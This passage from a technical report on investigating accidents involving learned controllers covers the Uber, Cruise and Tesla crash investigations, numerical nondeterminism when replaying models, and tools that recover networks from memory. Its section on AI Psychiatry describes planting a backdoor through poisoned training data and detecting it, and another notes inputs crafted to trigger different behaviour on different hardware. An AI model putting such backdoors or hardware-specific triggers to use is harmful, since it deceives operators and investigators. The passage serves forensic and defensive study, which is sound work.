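On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to supervise it.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, worked out how the software had labelled the woman and where it had predicted she would go. This table condenses the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

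| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
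| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the woman's earlier positions to predict her path, which erased part of the controller state in the control formula. A single position does not show which way someone is moving, so the software usually treated her as stationary. If a label lasted a little longer, the software predicted her path from her latest positions and the usual behaviour of that type of object. Vehicles and bicycles usually travel along a lane, but she was walking across it.

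At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman, but by 1.2 seconds it no longer could. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency manoeuvre because it was worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely. Hard braking could not, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

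An investigator can estimate the effect of these braking rules by hand. The car was about 22 metres from the woman when the pause began. Braking immediately at Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed to below 20 mph, assuming the brakes reached full force at once.

The changing labels are harder to explain. The NTSB found that the software never labelled the woman as a pedestrian because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. But the timeline does not show what in the sensor data made the label switch between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other".

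#### The evidence and who held it

Uber held most of the evidence. It gave the NTSB data covering about 39 minutes on public roads and played back the sensor readings when asked. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* identifies the software version and lists an Uber manager and a Volvo adviser as members of the group that examined the automation.

The investigators could check some of Uber's data against control modules that Volvo had built into the car. These modules recorded between 8 and 15 seconds around the impact, and their measurements of the car's motion agreed with Uber's. They did not record labels or predicted paths, so the NTSB had to rely on Uber for those.

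A camera inside the car showed the operator looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her distraction by a mobile phone, and that Uber's poor safety management contributed.

#### Two what-if tests

Uber's system had switched off Volvo's standard emergency braking. Volvo simulated how that braking would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movements. The simulated car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the results are somewhat optimistic.

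Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a version of its software from September 2018, six months after the crash. It told the NTSB that this version labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. This version kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, no longer had the one-second pause, and included other changes. Because Uber tested the changes together, the test can't show which one would have saved her. Uber would have had to add them to the original version one at a time to find out.

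### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her roughly 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find out why. Cruise (2024) then released a redacted version of Exponent's analysis, along with a law firm's report on how the company had dealt with regulators.

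Exponent found that the taxi's collision software had mistaken a frontal impact for a side impact. The software located an impact by checking where the tracked objects had been just beforehand. The woman's tracked position was wrong because she was so close to the taxi that its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg.

After a frontal impact, the taxi should have made an emergency stop and stayed there. After a side impact, Cruise had programmed it to pull over into the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but its digital map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not treat the position as valid and the taxi drove on. It stopped again only after detecting that one wheel was turning differently from the others.

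The software had also repeatedly stopped identifying the woman as a pedestrian, much as Uber's had changed its labels. Exponent ruled this out as a reason for the second movement because Cruise's collision software treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a pedestrian, so a steady label would not have changed its response.

#### Could the taxi have stopped in time?

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines in the two documents and draws attention to the seconds before the collision. The woman first walked across the taxi's lane. The taxi sped up by about 8 mph while she crossed, because a learned model predicted that she would be gone when it arrived. The software later predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them, but it checked only whether either would get in the taxi's way.

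Exponent's summary concludes that the taxi might have been unable to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that the taxi could have avoided her by braking 0.78 seconds before contact. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, so the software had about two seconds to react. Exponent's argument that a typical human driver would also have hit her is better supported.

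#### What the published analysis leaves out

Cruise held the video, sensor data and planning records that settled why the taxi moved. Exponent examined them frame by frame over several days at Cruise, using Cruise's viewing software, and interviewed its engineers. Exponent warns that it cannot guarantee the material was accurate or complete. The published report also redacts the software version and much of the description of how the software works, so outsiders can follow the reasoning but can't check much of it.

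Exponent's published conclusions do not explain how the map error arose or why the learned model made its predictions. Cruise's wider safety practices were outside the scope of both documents.

The law firm, Quinn Emanuel, reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but could not establish which video Cruise had shown the California Department of Motor Vehicles the day after the crash. The department suspended Cruise's permit three weeks later, accusing the company of not disclosing that the taxi had dragged the woman. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that its report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. Cruise recalled the collision software in November 2023, according to NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator.

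### Tesla in Key Largo, 2019

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to supervise it at all times. McGee dropped his phone and reached for it. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the car ran through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing next to the Tahoe. The crash killed Benavides Leon and badly injured Angulo.

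#### The missing crash data

*Paint It Black* (Kushner, 2026) follows the dispute over the data. The car's Autopilot computer should have stored five seconds of video and a "snapshot", from which engineers could reconstruct what the software had detected. David Riso, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator, removed the computer from the wreck, but only Tesla could decode its files. He took it to a Tesla service centre, where a technician connected it to another car. Riso later testified that the technician told him the file was corrupted.

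Tesla gave Riso one video and some records from the dashboard system, including the log of McGee's phone call. Riso closed the case more than a year after the crash, without the snapshot.

The car should also have sent its crash data to Tesla automatically. In November 2024, a lawyer for Tesla wrote that the data the company received did not include the crash video or the snapshot. By then Benavides's family and Angulo were suing Tesla. Their lawyers retrieved the computer, which had spent five years in evidence storage, and asked a hacker known as Green to help. Green had found security flaws in Tesla's computers before and reported them to the company.

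Green argued that a Tesla sends its crash files as one package, so if the company had received one video, it had received everything. He also expected the data on the computer to be recoverable even if someone had deleted the files. Deleting a file often removes only the record of its location, and the contents remain until something overwrites them. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that Green had found the data and that Tesla had then located a copy on its own servers.

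#### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla 33% responsible for a crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million. The award included $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025).

Michigan Public (2025) reported that Tesla and the plaintiffs disagree about the total Tesla owes. Before the trial, they had agreed to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. Tesla argues that the limit is based on only its own share of the compensation, which would reduce the total to $172 million. The plaintiffs argue that it is based on all the compensation, including the part the jury attributed to McGee, which would mean Tesla owes the full amount.

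In February 2026, the judge refused to set aside the verdict, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Tesla's appeal was pending in July, when the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court in a brief to overturn the verdict or cut the punitive damages (reported in 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026)).

The jury divided responsibility between Tesla and McGee without having to establish why the software computed what it did. Tesla argued that McGee had overridden the automatic speed control by pressing the accelerator. The NTSB made a similar finding about a later crash in Texas, in which a driver had pressed the pedal all the way down (Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). Pedal data can show who was controlling the speed, but investigators need the snapshot to find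 out what the software had detected. Even the snapshot may not explain why the only alert just before the crash came 1.65 seconds before impact.

Most comparable evidence never reaches a courtroom. In September 2026, 凤凰网 reported that Tesla had settled a case about a Model S that hit a parked fire engine in California in 2023, killing the Tesla's driver. The terms are confidential and there will be no trial.

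### What vehicles must record

Uber and Cruise could supply detailed evidence because they recorded far more than vehicle rules require. Many cars have an event data recorder, which stores measurements such as speed just before and during a crash (Wiacek, Firey and colleagues, 2025). A collision with a pedestrian may be too weak to trigger a recording. The US rule for these devices, Part 563, sets standards for manufacturers that choose to install them. It originally required five seconds of data before a crash, and in 2024 NHTSA issued a rule extending this to 20 seconds.

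UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without constant supervision. It requires a separate log of time-stamped events, including when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. It does not apply to Autopilot, which the driver must supervise, but it is useful to ask what each type of recorder would have contributed if all three cars had carried both:

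| Evidence | Event data recorder | Regulation 157 log |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of Uber's car before impact | Yes, if the impact triggered it | No |
| Uber's changing labels and predicted paths | No | No |
| Start of the Cruise taxi's second movement | No | Probably, as a manoeuvre to reach a safe stop |
| Mistaken side impact | No | No |
| Whether Autopilot was on | Not required | Yes |

These rules don't require the values that the software computed while reaching its decision, which is much the same weakness as in the recording standard for solar and wind plants.

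### Which lessons apply to infrastructure

The ordinary code around a learned model is worth checking first, because this takes relatively little effort and may reveal the cause without anyone having to interpret the model. The best-explained mistakes at Tempe and San Francisco were in rules that an engineer could read, such as the one that discarded the woman's earlier positions. Learned controllers in plants depend on similar code.

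Investigators could find those mistakes only because Uber and Cruise had logged intermediate values. A log of only the final commands from Uber's car would have shown it driving at a steady speed and then slowing slightly, with no sign that the software had detected anyone. A plant should keep its controller's forecasts and any estimates of plant conditions.

The Key Largo case shows the risk of using a learned controller whose logs only its supplier can decode. After an accident, the plant's operator would depend on the cooperation of a supplier that may be facing a lawsuit. The operator could require a documented file format in the purchase contract, keep its own copy of the logs and test that an outside specialist can read them. It would still want an independent check on the logs' contents, as Volvo's modules provided in Tempe. The historian or a fault recorder could provide one for values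 measured at the plant.

Another advantage of the car investigations would be hard to reproduce in infrastructure. Anyone watching the Tempe video can see a person pushing a bicycle, so the software's labels were obviously wrong. An engineer who reads that a controller set a pump to 75% can't tell from the number alone whether that was a mistake.

Car makers also build many copies of the same machine. The rest of Uber's Volvo test fleet ran the same software as the car in Tempe, and Tesla's technician could connect the computer from the wreck to another car. A chemical plant may have the only controller of its type, trained for one column with its own sensors and feedstock. Investigators there would have to test the controller on a simulator, possibly the one in which it learned the mistake.

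Plants also need to keep longer records than cars do. Six seconds of Uber's data covered the period from first detection to impact, whereas the pump accident took 40 minutes.

Finally, crashes on public roads attract outside investigators. After a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the NTSB opened an investigation and published preliminary information on 3 March (*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian*, 2026). If a learned controller ruins a pump on private property, the only investigation will probably be internal.

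## Experiments on whether a saved model gives the same output again

Investigators will often have to replay a decision on a different computer, because the original is damaged or back in service. The same model with the same inputs may then return a slightly different number. Investigators need to know how large a difference changing computers alone can produce. Otherwise, they may mistake rounding for tampering, or dismiss as rounding a difference that arose because they have the wrong model.

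### Why the order of addition matters

Computers usually store a model's parameters in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. Single precision, the common 32-bit format, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100 million, the numbers it can store are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect:

(10^8 + 1) − 10^8 = 0

(10^8 − 10^8) + 1 = 1

Both lines add the same three numbers. In the first, rounding removes the 1 before the subtraction. In the second, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 1 remains.

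A neural network consists largely of long sums. Each unit in the first layer of the pump's controller might multiply 300 readings by 300 learned weights and add up the products. A processor with 256-bit vector instructions handles eight 32-bit numbers at once, so it can keep eight running totals and combine them at the end. One with 512-bit instructions can keep sixteen. The two processors round at different points, so the last few digits of their answers may differ even when both are working correctly.

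### Groups of machines with identical outputs

In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) ran trained image-recognition networks on 75 hardware configurations with the same software. They grouped configurations whose outputs matched to the last bit and found up to 26 groups for a single network and input.

The 64 configurations that used ordinary processors (CPUs) fell into between 3 and 16 groups, depending on the network. A configuration's group depended mostly on which vector instructions its processor supported. The number of cores also mattered, because the software divides a sum among the cores and then combines their results. Nine Intel and AMD processor designs formed five groups when each used two cores but only three when each used sixteen, because each core's share of the work was then too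 small for the widest instructions. No CPU gave two different outputs for the same input, so a spare computer with the same processor, core count and software should replay a decision exactly.

Graphics chips (GPUs) were less predictable, and 39 of 99 outputs varied between runs on the same chip. A GPU can compute a network layer with any of several algorithms. The software times each one once, just before the first calculation, and picks the fastest, so the choice can depend on what else the computer is doing. In 33 runs on one Nvidia P100, the software chose six sequences of algorithms and produced four distinct outputs. Restarting the program can therefore change the arithmetic even when the model, inputs and chip stay the same. TensorFlow, the software in these tests, has a setting that takes the first available algorithm instead of the fastest. This helps make repeat runs on one GPU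 consistent, but another GPU may support different algorithms.

The deviations rarely changed the label a network gave to a natural image. To produce images where they did, Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021), in *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines*, adjusted pictures until a network's top two labels were almost tied. In an example from this work that Schlögl and colleagues presented later, the same network labelled one adjusted picture "shirt" with a confidence of 0.50000011 on an Intel processor and "coat" with a confidence of 0.49999996 on an AMD processor. In batches of 100 adjusted pictures from each of three datasets, the label differed between machines for 48, 12 and 3 pictures.

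The mathematical library can have the same effect. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, describes specially made pictures that a network classifies as cats with Intel's library and as dogs with Nvidia's. In principle, an attacker could design false sensor readings that trigger a harmful action on the plant's computer but not on the investigators'. This would probably be harder with a few hundred plant readings than with a picture, where an attacker can alter thousands of pixels unnoticed.

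### Converting a model for a small device

Engineers often compress a model before installing it on a small device, such as a PLC. One common method, quantization, replaces 32-bit floating-point numbers with 8-bit whole numbers and a scale factor. This can make replay easier, because whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, as long as the total fits in the space available.

In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) tested this on four Raspberry Pi boards with three designs of ARM processor, a type common in phones and embedded devices. A small 32-bit network gave identical outputs on all four boards for 1,000 pictures when it used the default software component for arithmetic. Switching one board to another component changed every output but none of the labels the network assigned to the pictures. The 8-bit version's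 outputs were identical to the byte on every board and with either component.

Two larger 8-bit networks also gave identical outputs on two of the boards, for 500 pictures each. The researchers also compared every intermediate value on a sample of 50 pictures and found no differences. They explained that the results match because a 32-bit total has room for 131,072 products of two of these 8-bit numbers, each product being at most 16,256, and the sums in these networks contain far fewer.

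The result does not extend to every 8-bit model. One instruction on some Intel and AMD processors adds two products and caps the sum at 32,767, so 200 × 90 + 210 × 90 gives 32,767 instead of 36,900. The total then depends on which products the software pairs. *Why can 2 times 3 sometimes equal 7 with Android's Neural Network* (alexanderganderson, 2021) explains that Android's tests for the drivers that run neural networks accepted 8-bit results that were off by one, after chip makers objected to stricter rules. A driver update could therefore change a model's output on a phone.

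Conversion also changes the model. In the ARM tests, the 8-bit version gave a different label from the 32-bit version for 2.7% of pictures with the small network, and for 8.0% and 6.8% with the larger ones. An investigator who replays the original 32-bit model may get a different decision from the one the converted model made, even with exactly the same inputs.

A plant also cannot rely on repeating the conversion later. In 2021 experiments, Schlögl and colleagues used three computers to convert three networks for small devices. Each converted file gave the same result on every computer, but for the two more complex networks, files converted on different computers gave different results. A plant should therefore archive the converted file it installed.

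Even with the right file, the surrounding software can affect a controller's performance. *LoopQ* (2026) tested compressed robot controllers in a simulator. When it ran the same 16-bit file on a different inference engine (the program that runs a trained model), the score fell by 3.7 percentage points over 2,016 tasks. About half of the drop seemed to come from random numbers, which one engine drew afresh for every call while the other reused a single sample. The rest may have come from a difference in how the engines prepared the inputs, but the tests did not prove this. The control formula represents the random draws as ξ and the preparation code as P, and neither is part of the learned parameters.

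Configuration files can also mislead investigators. In one of Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra's tests, they requested one component, and the software accepted the request but used a different one without reporting it. They discovered this only by checking which component had run, and they excluded the results. A plant's log should record both the component an engineer selected and the one the software used.

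### Language models on shared servers

Hosted language models can give different outputs for the same input even at a temperature of zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes this mainly to changes in batch size, which affect how the server splits up the sums. It argues that the popular explanation, that a GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong, since repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical results.

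The company asked a large open model to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, or pieces of text. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the researchers made the model add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 responses matched. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, this method took 42 seconds instead of 26. Operators of a plant that uses a language-model agent might well accept that delay, but they would usually need the supplier to make the change.

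A saved model can still give different outputs on different GPUs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that answers changed with the type and number of GPUs, as well as with the batch size. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested seven matrix multiplications on three types of Nvidia GPU. None gave the same bits on all three types with Nvidia's library and 32-bit arithmetic, but all seven did with software that fixed the order of addition. The method covers the multiplications that make up most of a language model's work, but not every operation.

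The same researchers also found an apparent hardware effect that was actually caused by the date. One model's standard template inserts the current date into the prompt, and when their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts seemed to give different answers on different GPUs. Investigators who replay an agent's decision a week later could also mistake a changed date for a hardware effect unless they restore the original date.

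#### Identifying the system from its answers

Numerical deviations can also help identify which system produced an answer. Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, built 30 systems from four inference engines, six implementations of attention (a central calculation in language models) and three types of GPU. They sent each system thousands of prompts and trained a classifier on the text of the answers. At a temperature of zero, the classifier identified all three components correctly every time, with as few as 113 prompts. At a temperature of 0.9, it identified the GPU in 58% of cases on average, compared with 33% for guessing.

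Some prompts were yes-or-no questions, such as whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. On three systems, the same model gave "yes" probabilities of 38%, 50% and 56%, and its answer on one system differed from its answer on the others.

A plant could use this method to check a supplier's claim about its equipment. But it would need to know the model and have reference systems to compare with, and a test after an accident would identify only the system in use during the test. It would be better to send the supplier the same prompts every day and keep the answers. At a temperature of zero, a sudden change in the pattern of answers would suggest that the supplier had altered something, even if the plant couldn't tell what.

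Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, used a known model's numerical outputs to tell most GPUs apart, with 83.9% to 100% accuracy. They could not distinguish two very similar ones, the RTX8000 and the RTX2080Ti, which suggests that either could replace the other in a replay.

### Processors that miscalculate

All these experiments involve processors that work as designed. A defective processor can return a wrong result without reporting an error, and operators of large data centres have found such chips in service. The method of Cooper and colleagues does not protect against this, because it assumes that every GPU does its arithmetic correctly.

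The size of the error depends on which bit is wrong. For a pump speed of 75% stored in single precision, a defect that changes the last bit shifts the speed by less than 0.00001 percentage points. A defect that changes the lowest bit of the exponent, which sets the number's scale, halves the speed to 37.5%. A replay on a healthy processor would return 75%, and the difference would look like tampering or the wrong model version.

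Investigators should therefore keep the original processor and repeat the calculation on it and on another of the same type. If only the original returns 37.5%, it is probably defective. But some defects appear only at certain temperatures or under heavy load, so a few correct results do not rule one out.

### When a tiny difference matters to a controller

Rounding is almost harmless if the output varies smoothly. The largest difference that Cooper and colleagues measured with 32-bit arithmetic was 4.9 × 10^−6 of the output's scale, or about 0.0005 percentage points for a pump speed that runs from 0 to 100%. Over the 40 minutes of the pump accident, an error of that size would have changed the amount of water removed from the 90,000-litre tank by 1.2 litres.

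If the controller chooses between separate actions, the same difference can have a large effect. Suppose it gives "open the bypass valve" a score of 0.5000001 and "keep it shut" a score of 0.5000000. A difference in the seventh decimal place could reverse the choice. *Retriever* (2026), a design for recording and replaying robot software, similarly warns that small numerical drift may flip a later threshold event. Such flips should be rare, because the scores have to be nearly equal.

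Feedback then determines whether the difference lasts. If each step multiplies a gap by a factor g, then after n steps:

gap after n steps = initial gap × gⁿ

A gap of 0.0005 points soon vanishes if the factor is 0.4, but grows to 5 points after 97 steps if the factor is 1.1. At one step a second, that takes less than two minutes. In a real plant, the factor would change from moment to moment, and physical limits would eventually stop the growth.

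Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the average growth of such gaps in simulated control tasks. They trained controllers with three learning methods and slightly disturbed the starting state. In three simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, the gap shrank under two of the methods and grew under the third. In four walking and running tasks, it grew under all three. Tilting one walker's body by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different movements after about 50 steps.

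Small deviations do not always change the overall result. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) note in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* that simulated robot runs do not repeat bit for bit. In one set of tests, with 10,000 runs per controller, redrawing the starting states changed success rates by less than a percentage point, no more than the noise between runs. A replay that relies on a plant model may vary in the same way.

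Changing the processor can alter individual runs when controllers learn while running. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulation of several learning agents that the researchers ran twice in each of 832 settings, with the same code and random seeds. The results differed in 443 settings. In one of these, the agents averaged 1.604167 collisions every time on one type of CPU and 2.000000 every time on another. Averages over eight seeds differed by only about 4% between the two sets of runs, so the processor affected these averages much less than it affected individual runs.

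No published experiment seems to measure how rounding affects a real plant's control loop, so applying these results to plants is an inference. Many industrial loops hold a level or temperature steady, and a loop that does this well should damp small differences in the controller's output. Sensor noise is also much larger than rounding error. Noise of 0.1% of a gauge's range, for instance, is about 200 times the largest difference in the 32-bit GPU tests. If a loop were so sensitive that rounding could cause an accident, noise would probably have caused trouble first. Rounding is therefore more likely to confuse an investigation than to cause the accident.

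### What tolerance a replay should meet

No single number suits every replay. The experiments support different limits for different situations:

| Replay | Reasonable tolerance |
|---|---|
| Same CPU type, core count and software | None; every bit should match |
| 8-bit model on another ARM board | None, if earlier tests on both boards matched |
| 32-bit model on a different processor | The largest difference in earlier tests, often a few millionths of the output range |
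| 16-bit model on a different processor | The largest difference in earlier tests, possibly a sizeable fraction of 1% |
| Choice between actions | Scores within the tolerance; a different choice only if the logged scores were nearly tied |
| Whole loop with a plant model | No step-by-step limit; compare the range of outcomes over repeated runs |

The exact match in the first row is realistic. You et al. achieved it for all 96,350 commands in their surgical simulator. On a GPU, an exact match may require fixing the choice of algorithms.

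If a replay will run on a different processor, engineers should measure the tolerance before an accident. They could run a day of recorded inputs through the model on both the plant's computer and the one reserved for investigations, then use the largest difference between the outputs as the tolerance. The pump controller makes 86,400 decisions a day, which would give a good picture of ordinary conditions. An accident may involve inputs outside the range recorded that day, where rounding has a larger effect. If a replayed output differs from the logged one by slightly more than the tolerance, investigators can repeat the replay in 64-bit arithmetic, which rounds much less. If the logged and replayed values are both very close to the 64-bit result, rounding is a plausible explanation for the difference.

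How much a saved model's output can differ between runs depends heavily on the number format. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, keeps only eight significant binary digits, so near 75 it can store numbers only in steps of 0.5. A pump controller that computed the final speed in this format could return 75% on one computer and 75.5% on another. With 32-bit arithmetic, a gap of half a percentage point would need another explanation.

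It is best to judge the tolerance in the equipment's units, such as percentage points of pump speed. Researchers often count how many leading binary digits two results share, but this can mislead. The confidences in the clothing example, 0.50000011 and 0.49999996, differ by less than a millionth, but even the first binary digits after their leading 1s differ, because the numbers lie on opposite sides of 0.5, a power of two.

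Investigators should also start each step of the replay from the logged inputs and controller state. Otherwise a harmless difference at 03:00 could grow until, by 03:30, the gap between the replay and the log exceeds any sensible limit.

Most of the mistakes in the pump example would be obvious by this standard. The missing random draw changed the proposed speed by 4 points and the retrained model changed it by 12, thousands of times more than 32-bit rounding would. A slightly retrained model is harder to detect because its output may match the old model's in most conditions, so a match at 03:30 alone is weak evidence that investigators have the right version. They should also replay several hours of decisions from before the accident, including any periods when the plant behaved unusually.

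## Experiments in recovering a model and finding the cause of its decision

To replay a decision, investigators need a copy of the model that made it. If the plant never archived one, or the controller kept learning after the last copy was made, the right version may exist only in the memory of the computer that was running it. Researchers have extracted neural networks from computer memory and run them again. Others have developed methods for finding out why an automated system acted as it did, and have tested them mainly on drones, driving software and image recognition.

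### Recovering a network from memory

Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychiatry*, describe a tool that rebuilds a network from two memory images, one of the computer's main memory and one of its GPU's. The GPU typically holds the parameters as long runs of unlabelled numbers, and main memory holds the records that link those numbers to the network's layers. The tool works in four steps:

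1. It finds the program that was running the network by following the operating system's list of active processes.
2. It searches the objects in that program for one with the structure of a neural network. Python, the programming language in these tests, keeps a list of objects so that it can free unused memory, and the tool uses this list.
3. It collects the name, type and shape of each layer, then looks for a block of numbers that fits. A layer with the shape 3 × 3 × 3 × 32 needs 864 numbers. In one test the tool found three candidates for such a layer and rejected two because their addresses did not lead to valid GPU memory.
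4. It builds an empty network with the same layers in a new program and fills it with the recovered numbers.

The researchers tested the tool on 30 models, covering five network designs and six versions of the software used to build and run networks (three of TensorFlow and three of PyTorch). The largest model had about 95 million parameters. The tool recovered every layer and parameter, and each rebuilt model matched the original's accuracy on test data, even on a different type of GPU. Recovery took between 74 seconds and six hours. All the models classified pictures or film reviews, and none was a controller, but the same software would store a controller's parameters in much the same way.

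The tool also worked on networks that were still learning. The researchers trained two image-recognition networks continuously and took a memory image every five minutes. Partway through, they added doctored pictures to the training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give the answer an attacker wants. The backdoor soon worked about 98% of the time on one network and every time on the other, and it still worked after the researchers returned to clean training data. Accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would have missed the attack.

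Investigators can test a recovered network for tampering much more thoroughly than one they can only query. In a separate experiment with traffic-sign networks, Oygenblik and colleagues used a test that examines a network's internal calculations. It found the backdoor in every poisoned model in about an hour and a half, with four false alarms in total. A test that could only send pictures to the network and observe its outputs ran for around two days per model and found none of the backdoors. Even a plant with a good archive could therefore use a memory image to check that the running model matched the archived one.

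### Recovering custom code

Parameters are not enough if the developers wrote their own type of layer, because investigators then lack the code to run it. In February 2026, *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues) presented a tool that also recovers the code. Python's compiled version of the code is in memory, though the original source usually is not.

The researchers demonstrated Zen on a drone's object-detection model. Zen identified 342 of the 59,054 functions in the memory image as belonging to the model. It compared the model's structure and code with a library of well-known open models, and the closest match was YoloV5. Three of the drone model's functions were altered versions of YoloV5's, and eight were new. Investigators could then install the ordinary YoloV5 software and use Zen to replace the three functions, add the eight and load the drone's parameters.

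Zen starts from a known model because a memory image rarely contains everything the original program depended on, such as outside software and temporary settings. The known model's normal software environment replaces the missing parts.

Zen rebuilt all 21 systems in the tests, seven well-known models and 14 customised versions of them. Nearly all performed exactly as the originals had. For two large language models and one customised version, however, the researchers checked only that the text from 100 samples looked reasonable, which a slightly altered model could pass.

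Every customised model in the tests was also a variant of one in Zen's library, but an industrial controller such as Yokogawa's FKDPP may not be based on any public model. A plant could prepare for this by taking a memory image when the supplier installs the controller, since Zen can add a model to its library from an image and a name. Archiving the software itself would be more useful, but a supplier that refuses to hand it over might still allow a memory image.

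### When a memory image is useful

Investigators have to take the image while the program is running, because a restart normally erases the parameters, just as it can erase a PLC's state. An accident can also destroy the computer. Georgia Tech gives the example of a drone that crashes in a remote field. Its researchers have developed FIRA, a tool to determine whether a tampered model caused such a crash.

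Copying a controller's memory can disrupt the plant. *AI Psychiatry* copied GPU memory with a method that stops the program, so operators would first have to switch to another controller. Some computers also keep models in a secure enclave, a protected part of memory that ordinary copying tools cannot read.

Both tools handle Python programs that use common neural-network software. A small network compiled into a PLC's program would need a different tool, as well as the specialist methods for reading a PLC's memory.

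As with a PLC, the image shows the controller as it was when copied, not when the accident happened. Suppose investigators take an image of the pump's controller at 04:40, an hour after the pump ran dry. If the model has fixed parameters and nobody has replaced it, the image will contain the parameters in use at the time of the accident. But the average inflow in memory will cover only the hour since the accident, and the previous speed will be from 04:39:59. If the controller updates its parameters every second, the image will contain parameters that have been updated 3,600 times since the accident. The image could supply the missing model, but investigators would still need logs of the inputs and the controller state.

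### Tracing the cause of drone crashes

Investigators who have the logs and a working copy of the software still have to find what went wrong. *From Control Model to Program* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2020) presents MAYDAY, a tool for doing this with drones. Ordinary flight logs record a drone's movements and major events, but not how its control program ran. MAYDAY adds this information to the log during the flight. After a crash, it looks for the first controller that behaved abnormally, then uses a map of how the controllers depend on each other to trace the problem back to a part of the program.

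The researchers used MAYDAY to investigate 10 crashes caused by real bugs in ArduPilot, a widely used open-source control program, and traced them to faults in the code. They also found that four recently patched bugs were still a danger. MAYDAY relies on detailed knowledge of hand-written controllers, so it would be hard to apply to a neural network, where no single instruction contains the mistake.

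RVPlayer (2022) is designed for what-if replays of drone flights. According to *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024), it separates environmental disturbances, such as wind, from the drone's own behaviour. Investigators can then change a setting and replay the flight with the same disturbances. If they replayed the recorded positions instead, the drone would follow its old path whatever they changed.

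The whole-loop replay of the pump used the same idea when it kept the inflow fixed and recalculated the level. Such a replay is harder when the surroundings react to the controller. On a road, other drivers may brake or swerve in response to a car, and Feng and colleagues argue that this makes RVPlayer's method hard to extend to driving. A plant with several controllers has a similar problem, because changing one may alter how the others respond.

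### Finding causes in driving software

#### Comparing predictions with later events

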